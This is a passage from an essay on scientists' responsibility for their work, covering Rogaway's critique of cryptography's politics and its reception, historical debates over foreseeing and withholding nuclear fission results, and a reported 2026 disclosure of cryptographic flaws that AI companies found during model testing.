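This is a sensible way to think about research, since nobody wants every cryptographer to work on the same thing, but it makes the individual's duty vague. Rogaway addresses nearly all his recommendations to individuals, and any one theorist can say that someone else should work on email. He came closer to a collective remedy when he told Waddell that public universities could ask job candidates how they saw their social responsibilities. He thought universities must not turn this into a test of political opinions, but that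 a candidate who claimed to have no social responsibilities was unsuitable.

### Did the campaigners build the bomb?

Rogaway compares cryptographers to the physicists who worked for disarmament after their colleagues built the atomic bomb. The comparison depends on his claim that, with few exceptions, these physicists had not built it themselves. He gives no figures or source for that claim.

The eleven signatories of the Manifesto fit the claim fairly well. Rotblat and Bridgman had worked for the Manhattan Project, and Einstein's letter to Roosevelt and Joliot-Curie's research on chain reactions had helped lead to it. Most of the other seven had no part in the bomb. But Russell chose people for their fame and for political balance, so the signatories are a poor sample of the disarmament movement.

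Rogaway's claim is wrong about the early American movement, which began inside the Manhattan Project. Szilard, Franck and Bethe all worked on the bomb and argued for restraint, and Rogaway himself cites Bethe's letter to President Clinton as an example of a physicist speaking out. Everyone who signed Szilard's petition also worked on the project, and both the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and the scientists' federation grew out of its laboratories.

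He may have been thinking of a different claim, that most of the people who built the bomb never campaigned against it. Rotblat believed this about his colleagues, and it is probably true. But it does not follow that most of the campaigners had no part in building the bomb.

The mistake weakens Rogaway's comparison more than his conclusion. In 1945 the scientists who built the weapon were among the first to protest, partly because nobody else knew about it. Their closest counterparts today are people who work on surveillance systems, such as Snowden, the NSA contractor who revealed what the agency was doing. Max Born is a better model for cryptographers who have never worked for such an agency. He had no part in the bomb but felt responsible for what physicists had done collectively. If cryptographers can protect people from surveillance, they have a reason to do so regardless of who campaigned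 in 1945.

### Two papers and two communities

Rogaway next has to show that cryptographers neglected privacy by choice. His main evidence is a comparison of two papers from the early 1980s.

In 1981 David Chaum published a method for hiding who is writing to whom. The sender encrypts an email in layers, one for each relay computer it will pass through. Each relay removes a layer, waits for a batch of messages, shuffles them and passes them on. Someone who watches all the traffic, and even controls some of the relays, should not be able to match senders with recipients. Chaum wanted to protect what people now call metadata, the kind of information the NSA later collected about Americans' telephone calls.

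The following year, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali published a precise definition of what it means for an encrypted message to reveal nothing about its contents. They also showed how to prove that an encryption method meets the definition, which involves showing that anyone who could break the method could also solve a mathematical problem experts believe is very hard.

By October 2015, Chaum's paper had 4,481 citations and Goldwasser and Micali's had 3,818. For each paper, Rogaway looked up where the ten most-cited works citing it had appeared, and the two lists had no venue in common. Nine of the ten citing Goldwasser and Micali appeared at leading conferences on cryptography, theoretical computer science and computer security, and the other at a conference on mobile networks. The ten citing Chaum appeared in journals, conferences and workshops on networks, operating systems and privacy,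 none of which specialised in cryptography.

Rogaway noticed that the papers that followed Goldwasser and Micali presented themselves as answers to scientific questions, while those that followed Chaum began with a social or political need. He rejects the explanation that cryptographers neglected Chaum's problem because his paper was less mathematical. Other researchers eventually defined the problem formally, in 2003. By then cryptographers had eagerly taken up multiparty computation, in which several people calculate a joint result without revealing their own data, even though it was harder to define. He concludes that cryptographers almost seem to have pushed Chaum's problem aside on purpose.

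The comparison shows that the two lines of research ended up in separate communities, but it gives much less support to Rogaway's explanation. He chose both papers himself and looked at only ten successors of each. Hiding traffic on a network is partly an engineering problem, so networking researchers would naturally publish it at their own conferences. Figures on how often cryptography conferences rejected such papers would help, but he has none.

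Rogaway also quotes an NSA employee's report on a 1992 cryptography conference. The employee was pleased to find almost nothing there that threatened the agency's work. Rogaway adds that the NSA newsletter that printed the report in 1994 never mentioned academic cryptographers again, but the available issues stop in 1997, which weakens the point.

Rogaway's own technical career is better evidence that habit can keep a field away from useful problems. When he went to work for IBM in 1991, he found engineers looking for a fast way to check that nobody had altered a message. Theorists had ignored this problem and almost everything else about encryption in which both sides share a key. He and his colleague Mihir Bellare worked on such problems with the theorists' own mathematical tools, and engineers eventually adopted many of the results. But companies wanted these results, while a method for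 hiding people's contacts from governments and internet companies has fewer rich customers.

### Identity-based encryption

Rogaway's clearest example of a design that shifts power is identity-based encryption. In ordinary public-key encryption, Bob's computer makes a pair of keys. Bob gives everyone the public key, which can only lock messages, and keeps the private key, which unlocks them. Before Alice can write to him, she has to find his public key and check that it is his. People find this inconvenient and often get it wrong.

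In 1984 the cryptographer Adi Shamir suggested using a person's email address as their public key, so that a sender who already knows the address doesn't have to look up a key. Dan Boneh and Matthew Franklin later found a practical way to do this.

However, Bob can no longer make his own private key, because if he could work it out from his address, so could anyone else. A central authority has to make it for him, using a master secret that only the authority knows. The authority can therefore calculate every user's private key, including those of people who have not joined yet. A government that wanted to read everybody's messages would need to force or trick only one organisation.

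Rogaway complains that cryptographers rarely draw attention to the central authority's power in identity-based encryption, where it can calculate any user's key. Their papers call the authority a "private key generator", which sounds more like software than an organisation with power over its users. He says he does not regard the technology as fascist, and that it can be improved, for example by splitting the master secret among several organisations so that none can calculate anyone's key alone. But he thinks technologies tend to keep their initial tendencies.

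How much this matters depends on who runs the system. A company that already has the right to read its employees' work email gains little power from identity-based encryption, but a national email service would gain a great deal. *Reflecting on the moral character of cryptographic work*, an essay that the cryptographer Alin Tomescu wrote ten years after Rogaway's, suggests using a version of the method for a quite different purpose, to hide orders on cryptocurrency exchanges until it is too late for other traders to exploit them.

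Rogaway believes conventional encryption tends to help ordinary people rather than the powerful, because it is cheap, easy to share, and can stop even a government from reading a message without the key. But the effect depends on the whole system and on who holds the keys. A film company, for example, can use encryption to control what customers do with a film they have paid for.

### Differential privacy and an expert's objection

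Rogaway is harsher about differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics about a group without exposing its members. The database adds a little random noise to each answer, so the answers are almost equally likely whether or not any one person's record is included. A hospital could report roughly how many patients have a disease without letting anyone work out whether a neighbour is among them.

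Rogaway has three objections to the usual description of differential privacy. It treats the database's owner as trustworthy and the people who query it as the threat, although owners, thieves and governments with access to all the data are more dangerous. It counts only harm to individuals, while surveillance can also harm whole communities. It also assumes that somebody should be collecting the data.

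Rogaway showed this criticism to Ilya Mironov, an expert on differential privacy, and printed his reply. Mironov said that the mathematical definition does not require a trusted owner of the data. He said an organisation might use the method to keep its own analysts from seeing the raw records. There is also a "local" version, in which people keep their data on their own devices and calculate the answers together.

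Rogaway accepted all this but did not change his mind. He answered that a real system has to keep the data somewhere, even if a definition is neutral about where. He expected designers to almost always choose central databases, because they are efficient and familiar and because authorities like to have the data.

Mironov's objection is sound, and Rogaway answers it with a prediction about institutions rather than a criticism of the mathematics. That prediction has been only partly right. The US Census Bureau used a central database for its 2020 census, but Google and Apple have used local versions of differential privacy to gather statistics from browsers and phones. Rogaway's complaint that nobody asks whether to collect the data applies to both approaches.

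### Who pays for the research

Rogaway also suspects that military money has turned American cryptographers away from privacy. He examined papers from CRYPTO, the field's best-known conference, that acknowledged outside funding from American sources. Fewer than 15% of these papers listed Department of Defense funding from 2000 to 2010, compared with 25% in 2011 and 65% from 2012 to 2015.

Such a large rise is hard to dismiss, but Rogaway counted papers rather than money. A paper with one small military grant among five counts the same as one the military funded entirely. The count also covers only one conference and only American funding. It includes grants from IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies but is not part of the Department of Defense. Rogaway could find no statistics on the whole field, and says only that most outside funding in the United States "may" now come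 from the military.

The figures also cannot show that the money changed what anyone studied, so Rogaway relies on individual cases for that. In 1996, he writes, the NSA tried to stop him from getting a grant from the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, and he found out only because an annoyed official refused and told him. An internal NSA history expresses regret that the agency failed to spot the grant application behind RSA, one of the most widely used encryption methods. These cases show that the NSA tried to influence research but failed both times.

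Tor, a network that hides its users' identities in much the way Chaum had proposed, is an awkward case for Rogaway because the American military helped pay for it. He replies that large governments contain people with conflicting aims, and that some officials can support Tor while others try to undermine it. He is surely right, but then we cannot infer much from a military grant about whom the research will help.

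Rogaway is more persuasive about the political uses of speculative research. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a company compute on a customer's data without decrypting it. In 2014 an official of DARPA, a military research agency, imagined the government using it to collect everyone's data in encrypted form and unlock only suspects' records, with a court's permission. Rogaway thought this made no technical sense. He worried that funding such work let officials appear to care about privacy while they kept collecting data.

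### Why surveillance matters so much to him

Until the Snowden disclosures, Rogaway thought environmental damage and America's wars were more serious than surveillance, but he changed his mind about how surveillance affects politics. He argues that privacy, like security, is a public good, because people who want to change society need to talk without the authorities listening. This is his answer to FBI director James Comey, who had been describing privacy as something individuals want and security as something everyone needs, and saying that society must balance the two.

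Rogaway's best evidence is the FBI's history under J. Edgar Hoover, when the bureau watched political movements whose members were mostly law-abiding. It used recordings to try to drive Martin Luther King to suicide. In 1971 activists exposed some of the bureau's spying by burgling one of its offices, and Rogaway doubts that they could get away with it today.

These cases show that an agency with such powers can abuse them. Rogaway goes further and predicts that mass surveillance will make people compliant and shallow. He relies mostly on novels and social theorists to support this, and eventually says that people know by instinct that constant monitoring is "no life at all", which gives readers who don't share that instinct little reason to agree.

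He also tells Waddell that making encryption harder to get would not stop terrorists, who would find it anyway. That may be true of determined terrorists, but many criminals are lazy or careless and use whatever comes with their phones, so encryption that is switched on by default does deprive the police of some evidence. Rogaway could still argue that this loss is worth accepting.

### What he asks cryptographers to do

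*Radical CS* (Rogaway, 2023), a talk for an American standards agency, condenses the essay's advice into thirteen points, summarized below.

- Do more research against surveillance, and look for problems in the practical needs of people who want privacy.
- Consider what a problem is worth to society, and be honest about why you are working on it.
- Treat ordinary people as the ones the work is for.
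- Take adversaries seriously. Ask what research would frustrate the NSA, then do it, and stop drawing adversaries as cartoon devils.
- Think twice before accepting military money, and use your academic freedom.
- Learn how whole computer systems work, and keep an open mind about unfamiliar mathematical models.
- Use privacy tools and improve them.
- Build a "cryptographic commons" of free services that no large company or spy agency controls.

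Rogaway admits that he is a strange person to recommend privacy tools, since he dislikes using technology and did not own a smartphone. But he thought of one of his research problems within days of trying a private messaging program called Pond. The problem was how two people who share a password could exchange messages through a server without revealing to the server who was talking to whom, or whether anyone was talking at all.

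Another of his projects used technical work to make spying harder. An ordinary encryption key is tiny, so an intruder who gets into a computer can copy it instantly. Rogaway, Bellare and Daniel Kane proposed keys of up to several terabytes, too big to smuggle out easily. To keep the system fast, the computer reads only a small random sample of the key's bits each time and condenses them into a key of normal size. An intruder who has stolen part of the big key will know or guess some of the sample, so the sample must be large enough to make up for this. The team calculated that if an intruder had taken half as much information as the key contains, a sample of about 820 bits would still give the usual level of protection, as hard to beat as guessing 128 coin tosses in a row.

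Rogaway wants cryptographers to ask how to make surveillance more expensive. Agencies will watch everyone if it costs almost nothing. They will have to choose their targets if each one adds to the bill. This would not stop an agency determined to spy on one person, and Rogaway says that cryptography alone cannot defeat organisations that collect software flaws, infiltrate companies and influence technical standards. His modest aim of raising the cost is easier to defend than his sweeping remarks about the failure of the field.

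### How cryptographers replied

Soon after the lecture, Rogaway told Waddell that he had received many friendly emails and essentially no hostile ones, though he wondered whether his critics were keeping quiet. In 2023 he said that nobody in the field had openly disputed his main claims.

A few people questioned parts of the argument. Carboni (2015) wrote in *Cryptography is not a science currently*, a mailing-list post sent three days after the lecture, that cryptographers had known about the moral side of their work since the 1970s, when Diffie and Hellman criticized a government encryption standard for its short keys. But Rogaway uses the same episode to show that cryptographers used to care more about politics, so it hardly counts against him.

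Computational Complexity's *On Phillip Rogaway's The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2016) raised the better question of whether cryptographers had done good research that nobody was using, or whether the failure lay in computer security more broadly. The blogger still leaned toward Rogaway's view. One reader replied that academics had produced very little for anyone to use, while telling journalists and funders that they were solving urgent problems. Both explanations have some truth. Rogaway suspected that the NSA got around encryption mostly by buying ways into badly written software, which better cryptography would not have prevented.

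The cryptography group at the University of Bristol discussed the essay that March. The Bristol Crypto blog's *Study group* (2016) summarised it sympathetically but said that working only with organisations that share one's values sounded "easier said than done" for researchers not yet established. Rogaway partly concedes this. He thought a cryptographer could live well enough on civilian grants but could not support ten students, and a computer architect had told him that nobody in computer architecture could manage without military money.

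Tomescu has mixed feelings about Rogaway's essay. When he was a graduate student in 2015, it reassured him that his work on secure keys for private email was worth doing. He then became a full-time researcher and was, in his words, "wonderfully-distracted" by cryptographic puzzles. He worries that moral appeals put people off or exhaust them, and thinks people's duties to themselves and their families should usually come before their duties to society.

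Tomescu also doubts that anyone can easily tell which research is useless. Rogaway complained that most academic work was "crypto-for-crypto", which helped neither businesses nor privacy, and thought it very uncertain that homomorphic encryption would ever be practical, but Apple now uses it. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing why, would have looked like a pure puzzle in 1986 and now protect the privacy of some digital payments. Tomescu accepts that Rogaway may still have been right about where the money should go, but these examples show that a field which funded only obviously useful work would lose some of its best tools.

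### Cryptography for whom?

Other cryptographers thought that Rogaway had not gone far enough. Kamara gave a keynote at CRYPTO in August 2020, after police in the United States had killed George Floyd and Breonna Taylor. According to Brown CS's *Seny Kamara Keynotes CRYPTO 2020* (2020), he told the audience that those deaths were why he was giving a nontechnical talk. In his slides, *Crypto for the People*, he credited a single encryption standard with adding $250 billion to the American economy, and then asked who benefits from cryptography. *How Cryptography Lets Down Marginalized Communities* (Newman, 2020) notes that even when encryption reaches marginalized communities, it has usually been adapted from research meant for other people.

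Kamara supported Rogaway even though Rogaway's essay cites one of Kamara's papers as an example of research that takes mass collection for granted and merely tries to limit misuse. After the keynote, a doctoral student wrote to Kamara that he was not sure he could justify an academic career. Their conversations led to ReCAP, a workshop organised by three doctoral students for research on the social side of cryptography.

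Leah Rosenbloom, one of the organisers, applies Rogaway's question to people who want to help activists. Rosenbloom's *Cryptography and Collective Power* argues that cryptographers too often imagine what activists need instead of asking them. Security tools usually assume one person with one device and one identity, for example, but members of a protest group may share tools and trust each other for some purposes and not others. Rosenbloom wants designers to start with the needs of a particular group and work with its members.

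Rogaway's own experience supports this. A conversation with a journalist led him to work on secret sharing, a way of splitting a secret so that several people must combine their parts to recover it. The usual method has practical flaws, such as giving a wrong answer without warning if someone has altered a part. He and two colleagues published a better version in 2020, which other researchers had cited six times by 2023. Even the journalists who had raised the problem did not seem to need a technical solution.

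Martin Albrecht, Rikke Bjerg Jensen and others have studied people to find out what they need. In a pilot study, they interviewed people remotely about the protests in Hong Kong (listed in Social Foundations of Cryptography, *Reading List*). They found that the protesters cared more about the group's security than about each individual's, and that standard definitions of security did not match what the protesters needed when somebody's phone was compromised. In 2026 EUROCRYPT, one of the IACR's main conferences, accepted a paper in which Jensen and three colleagues propose using ethnography, the close study of how people live and work together, to decide what cryptography should protect. They say that cryptographers test their methods very carefully but choose their goals mostly by intuition (Social Foundations of Cryptography, 2026).

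### Has the field moved his way?

In 2023 Rogaway said that undergraduates read his essay widely but that it had brought about "no recognizable change within the field", and he graded it B minus. By then he was worried about far more than surveillance. He argued that computer science as a whole tends to strengthen large companies and the rich, and that computer scientists should first ask of any project whether to build it at all. A year later he told Con Diaz that essays and talks had "never moved the needle" and that things had got steadily worse. He was still happier with the essay than with most of his technical work, and thought that changing the culture of a whole field might never have been possible.

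His verdict on research may be a little too pessimistic. The ReCAP workshop did not exist in 2015, and a leading conference has now accepted a paper based on ethnography. Writers in other fields have also taken up his argument. *Ethical Dimensions of Visualization Research* (2018) applies it to the design of charts and graphics, and *Teaching Resources for Embedding Ethics in Mathematics* (2023) sets it as an essay topic. But these developments do not amount to a change in what most cryptographers study.

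Funding has changed more, though not in a way that pleases Rogaway. Tomescu credits cryptocurrency companies with most of the recent progress on zero-knowledge proofs and thinks their money lets cryptographers give up military funding, though these companies also have interests of their own. Rogaway wanted cryptographers to give up military funding, but he told Con Diaz that many colleagues were trying to get rich from "fanciful stories about cryptocurrency and blockchains".

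Everyday encryption has changed the most in the way Rogaway wanted. In the essay, he welcomed WhatsApp's use of strong encryption, which the company finished extending to all its users in April 2016. Facebook Messenger made such encryption the default for personal conversations in 2023. Billions of people can now send messages that the company carrying them cannot read.

This is a large gain in privacy, but it falls well short of what Rogaway wanted. The service can still see who is writing to whom and when, which Chaum had tried to hide in 1981. Some systems are also weaker than they sound. Cryptography Engineering's *A bit more on Twitter/X's new encrypted messaging* warns that a six-digit PIN is too weak to protect a user's keys, because an attacker can try all million possibilities. Slowing each guess with scrypt, a method Rogaway had praised as a good example of research for privacy,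 would probably not be enough.

The spread of encryption also does not show that academic cryptographers took his advice. Companies had their own reasons to act after the Snowden disclosures embarrassed them. WhatsApp used a design by Moxie Marlinspike and Trevor Perrin, who were building a messaging program outside the universities. Rogaway had already pointed out that tools such as Tor came from outside the main academic field and used mostly old, basic cryptography.

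Rogaway gave his highest grade, a B plus, to the ethics course he taught from 2004 to 2024, which he thought had changed many students' values. He taught it to about 24 students at a time and never found a way to teach it to more.

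## Can scientists foresee the uses of their work?

Rogaway wants cryptographers to choose problems for their effect on society, which assumes that they can predict that effect. Most of the other duties people have assigned to scientists depend on the same assumption. A physicist cannot warn the public about a weapon, or refuse to help build it, before anyone has thought of it.

### What scientists intend, foresee and should foresee

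Philosophers disagree about when scientists are responsible for the outcomes of their work. The narrowest standard covers only the outcomes they intend. A broader one adds the outcomes they foresee and bring about anyway, and the broadest adds those they should have foreseen but didn't.

The philosopher John Forge defends the broadest standard in his 2008 book *The Responsible Scientist*. According to a review by Arribas-Ayllon and Gunnarsdóttir, he thinks the narrowest standard gives scientists a blanket excuse. Someone who designed a bomb out of curiosity, for example, could say that he never intended anyone to die. Forge judges what scientists should have foreseen by whether they were in a position to know it. He thinks all scientists know at least that science affects people, if only because they promise benefits when they apply for grants.

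Douglas derives a similar standard from the ordinary duties not to be reckless or negligent. She judges negligence by what a reasonable scientist in the same field would have noticed. This is easier to establish for scientists than for most people, because they constantly discuss the implications of their work with one another. Before the Trinity test, for instance, Manhattan Project scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on earth, a possibility nobody outside the project could have known to ask about. Hans Bethe investigated and found that this could not happen.

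But Bethe was checking whether the experiment itself was dangerous, a question he could answer with physics. Predicting what governments and companies will do with a result is much harder. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that science is unpredictable because nobody knows what researchers will find or what other people will make of it. Forge rejects the first reason because most scientists expect results that fit existing theory, and inventors who apply for patents have to describe a use. He accepts the second for real innovations, in which several lines of research come together unexpectedly. He concludes that scientists can sometimes foresee where their research will lead.

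Research can have foreseeable uses even when it is called "pure". Forge (2008), in *Outcomes of Scientific Research*, argues that pure and applied research differ in their aims and setting, not in their content. Fermi's 1942 reactor, for example, confirmed important theoretical work, opened the way to nuclear power and was the first step in making plutonium for bombs. The uses of highly theoretical work, however, usually come as a surprise. Einstein thought of his formula E = mc² as a peculiarity that nobody would ever confirm, but physicists later used it to estimate the power of a nuclear bomb. Forge thinks this unpredictability excuses few scientists, since most solve smaller puzzles within established theories.

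### Rutherford and Szilard in 1933

*Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) recounts that physicists had talked about atomic energy for more than thirty years before anyone discovered fission. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy described the earth as a storehouse of explosives that might only need a detonator. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914. Two years later Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, said he hoped nobody would learn to release the energy until people had learned to live in peace.

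In September 1933 Rutherford told a scientific meeting that anyone who thought people could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal" was "talking moonshine". He was right about the means then available, though writers often quote the remark as a blunder. His colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, but only about one proton in 100 million split an atom. At one million electronvolts per proton, an experimenter therefore put in about six million times as much energy as came out.

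Rutherford's remark bothered Leo Szilard, who began looking for a self-sustaining reaction. He realised that neutrons might sustain one if some element gave off two for each one it absorbed. He also presented Rutherford with a version of the idea that used other particles, but Rutherford knew how rarely such collisions succeeded. Szilard told his friend Edward Teller that Rutherford had thrown him out of his office. In 1934 Szilard began applying for patents, and he later assigned the one on chain reactions to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

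Szilard had foreseen the weapon without knowing how anyone could make it. He thought beryllium, and later indium, might sustain a chain reaction, but he was wrong about both. In the last days of 1938 he gave up and asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent, just after Hahn and Strassmann had discovered fission. He cancelled the request a month later, when he heard about their discovery.

Rutherford was not negligent by Douglas's standard, because most experts shared his doubts and he did not ignore the danger. Around 1930 he told a senior defence official that nuclear experiments might one day matter to Britain's security. In 1936 he said that even the most imaginative scientist could rarely foresee the ultimate effect of a discovery, and suggested that the government set up a committee to watch for harmful applications.

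The discovery of fission made the danger much easier to see. On 25 January 1939 the Columbia physicist John Dunning wrote in his notebook, "Here is real atomic energy!" The next day he noted that a self-sustaining reaction would be possible if fission released more neutrons. At Berkeley, Oppenheimer first thought he had proved that fission could not happen, but then he saw the evidence and was soon talking about bombs.

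Nobody could yet tell whether a chain reaction would work. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris found that each fission releases two or three neutrons, but Weart points out that they had not predicted this. Physicists also could not foresee in April 1939 how governments would respond. Niels Bohr told colleagues that a bomb would take "the entire efforts of a country", by which he meant that nobody would build one. He judged the difficulty fairly well but underestimated how much a government at war would spend.

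### G. H. Hardy and number theory

The British mathematician G. H. Hardy, who hated war, took comfort in the uselessness of his subject. In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940) he wrote that nobody had found a warlike purpose for relativity or for number theory, the study of whole numbers. He thought it "very unlikely that anyone will do so for many years".

G. H. Hardy was already out of date when he wrote in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940) that no one had yet found a warlike use for relativity. At Christmas 1938, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch had used relativity's relation between mass and energy to check how much energy fission releases, and in 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls told the British government how to build a bomb.

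Number theory took longer. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised RSA, a form of public-key encryption. Each user chooses two very large prime numbers (numbers divisible only by 1 and themselves) and multiplies them. Anyone who knows the product and a second public number can encrypt a message. Decrypting it requires a secret number, which is easy to calculate from the two primes. Experts believe that if the primes are large enough, an ordinary computer cannot recover them from the product in a reasonable time. The method relies on a theorem that Leonhard Euler proved in the eighteenth century.

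Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British codebreaking and intelligence agency GCHQ, had been the first to find this use for number theory. He developed essentially the same method in 1973, but the agency kept it secret until 1997.

Hardy could not reasonably have foreseen public-key encryption, because it is useful only to people with electronic computers. His prediction about number theory held for about thirty years. But he was wrong to treat the lack of a known use as a reason to think the subject harmless. Experts still misjudge the uses of research, as Rogaway did with fully homomorphic encryption.

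### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Scientists who foresee a harmful use of a result may have a duty to withhold it. Szilard had suggested this by 1935, when he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard tried to arrange this after the discovery of fission.

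On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie that fission might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and promised to cable if the Americans agreed on a plan. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, so in March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons, though not yet how many.

Fermi's and Szilard's groups at Columbia had made the same discovery. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Teller then urged Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi believed that publishing was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to follow the majority and asked the journal to delay publication.

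On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré, cabled the French with a more detailed plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, so that they could prove who made a discovery first. The journals would delay printing the papers, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately. Two leading British physicists supported the plan. Bohr doubted that it would work but went along with it, and a rival group in Washington also agreed to it.

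The French replied that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". They had read a press report that the Washington group had already announced the crucial result. In fact that group had found a few neutrons that come out seconds after fission and cannot sustain a chain reaction. Szilard explained this, but Joliot-Curie cabled back that he would publish.

He had several reasons. He believed in openness among scientists, and he doubted that every laboratory would keep to an agreement that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. If a rival published first, he might lose the money he needed to develop nuclear power. He also expected private copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union. Like most physicists, he thought that a bomb would need tons of natural uranium and was many years away.

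These were sensible reasons, but publication had serious consequences. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true average is about 2.5, so a chain reaction looked easier than it was. Within days, German scientists wrote to the education ministry and the army about nuclear energy and explosives, and the physicist George Thomson alerted the British government. The paper Szilard had tried to stop helped to start the German project that he and Einstein warned Roosevelt about that August. But German physicists could have counted the neutrons themselves, so secrecy would probably only have delayed the German project.

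### Self-censorship in 1940

American physicists eventually stopped publishing. In February 1940 Szilard asked the *Physical Review* to hold back his own paper on how to build a reactor. That spring Fermi measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it absorbs few enough to be suitable for a reactor. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but a senior colleague at Columbia persuaded him to agree.

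In May 1940, Louis Turner at Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that uranium in a reactor would turn into a new element, later named plutonium, that could also undergo fission. Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. Szilard persuaded him to delay the paper. But in June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had observed the first step of the process Turner described but had not connected it with fission. McMillan and Abelson come closer to negligence than Rutherford or Hardy, because they worked in the right field and Turner had already made the connection.

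Scientists as far away as Britain protested about the letter. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee he chaired. The committee circulated sensitive papers privately and promised to publish them later with their original dates, so the authors would get credit. Within weeks it controlled all American publication on fission, without government help. When Glenn Seaborg's group discovered plutonium that winter, it too submitted its results, and the details stayed secret until after the war, according to Inference (2021).

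Weart, writing in 1976, thought that withholding Fermi's carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German physicists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, so they used heavy water instead and never got enough of it. But a reactor is only one step towards a plutonium bomb, and Germany's leaders decided in 1942 that any bomb would take too long. Secrecy also hindered the Allies, since British scientists didn't have the figure either and dismissed carbon too. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals no longer mentioned fission, took the silence as a clue, and wrote to Stalin to urge him to build a bomb.

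### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each, while testing models it had not yet released, had independently discovered mathematical flaws in cryptographic methods that internet users rely on. The flaws have existed since the methods were created. The companies did not name the algorithms, explain how they found the flaws or say exactly when they found them. They told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

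They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the new American post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers and use different mathematics. Three days earlier, the NSA had urged a faster move to those standards. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to them in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

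Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Publishing the attacks endangered nobody, because neither affected any system in use, and it let other people check them. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone could run the HAWK attack on a weakened version of the scheme in a few hours, though the AES result was harder to verify.

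The public cannot check the December findings in this way and has to trust the few people who have seen them. But Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, 2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI needed much less foresight than Szilard did. A method of breaking encryption that people already use has an obvious harmful use, whereas in early 1939 nobody knew whether a bomb was possible. The companies were also looking for such weaknesses. Forge argues that scientists are responsible for what they discover as well as what they publish, because they choose what to look for when they begin. The companies defend the search by arguing that early discovery gives defenders time to act and that other laboratories could find the same weaknesses. That is a strong defence, particularly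 since two companies found weaknesses separately, but it works only if users replace the old methods before an attacker can exploit the weaknesses.

The comparison with fission is weakest here. Nobody could replace uranium with a safer element, so Szilard's plan could only delay other countries, and he could not say when secrecy should end. Users can replace weak cryptography, and after that the companies could publish their methods with much less risk, although new encryption cannot protect messages that somebody has already intercepted and stored. The companies also had to reveal that the weaknesses exist, since few organisations would hurry to replace their systems without a reason. Rivals can infer from this that a search is worthwhile, and Szilard wanted to avoid giving even that hint.

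Szilard also tried to get scientists in several countries to agree, and one refusal was enough to defeat him. Anthropic and OpenAI needed only each other's agreement and that of one government. This made secrecy easier, but it gave the American government an advantage over everyone else. The NSA protects American communications and breaks other people's codes, so it has reason to want the weaknesses fixed at home and to exploit them abroad. It is unclear from the joint statement whether the government promised not to use them.

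### How much scientists could foresee, and when

| Case | Stage of the work | What scientists could foresee | What they could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1933 | Speculation about a possible process | A terrible weapon, if anyone could release the energy | Which element would work, or whether any would |
| Number theory, 1940 | Theory with no known application | Almost nothing about its use in secret communication | Computers and public-key encryption |
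| Fission, spring 1939 | First measurements | A possible chain reaction, and perhaps a bomb | How much uranium a bomb needed, and whether a government would pay for it |
| Neptunium, June 1940 | A known process with a missing link | A route to a new bomb material | How well the new material would work |
| Cryptographic weaknesses, 2026 | A working method of attack | Harm to people who use the affected systems | Who else would find the weaknesses, and when |

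Scientists could foresee specific uses only once they knew of a process that might work. A general duty to predict the uses of all research would therefore ask too much of Hardy, but from early 1939 it was reasonable to expect nuclear physicists to think about bombs.

By then they had little time to act. Only ten weeks passed between Dunning's notebook entry and Joliot-Curie's final refusal, and Szilard spent much of that time trying to persuade colleagues that there was anything to discuss. Scientists in a field where dangerous results are likely should agree beforehand whom to tell and what to withhold, even if they cannot yet predict those results.

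## Does it matter if one scientist refuses?

Scientists deciding whether to take weapons work often reason that refusing would change nothing, because someone else would take the job. This is the replaceability argument. Hans Bethe gave it as one of his reasons for working on the H-bomb, and Geoffrey Hinton consoled himself with it when he began warning about AI. People also use it to defend arms sales. Christensen's *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* mentions an allegation that Prince Charles defended his appearance at a Dubai arms fair by saying that if Britain didn't sell arms, "someone else will".

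In full, the argument goes like this:

1. The difference someone makes by taking a job is the gap between what happens if they take it and what would happen if they refused.
2. If they refused, somebody else would do the same work equally well.
3. Taking the job therefore makes no difference to the outcome.
4. Taking a job is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse.
5. Taking the job is therefore not wrong.

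Anyone who thinks one scientist's refusal matters has to deny the factual claim that somebody else would do the same work or the ethical claim that only outcomes matter.

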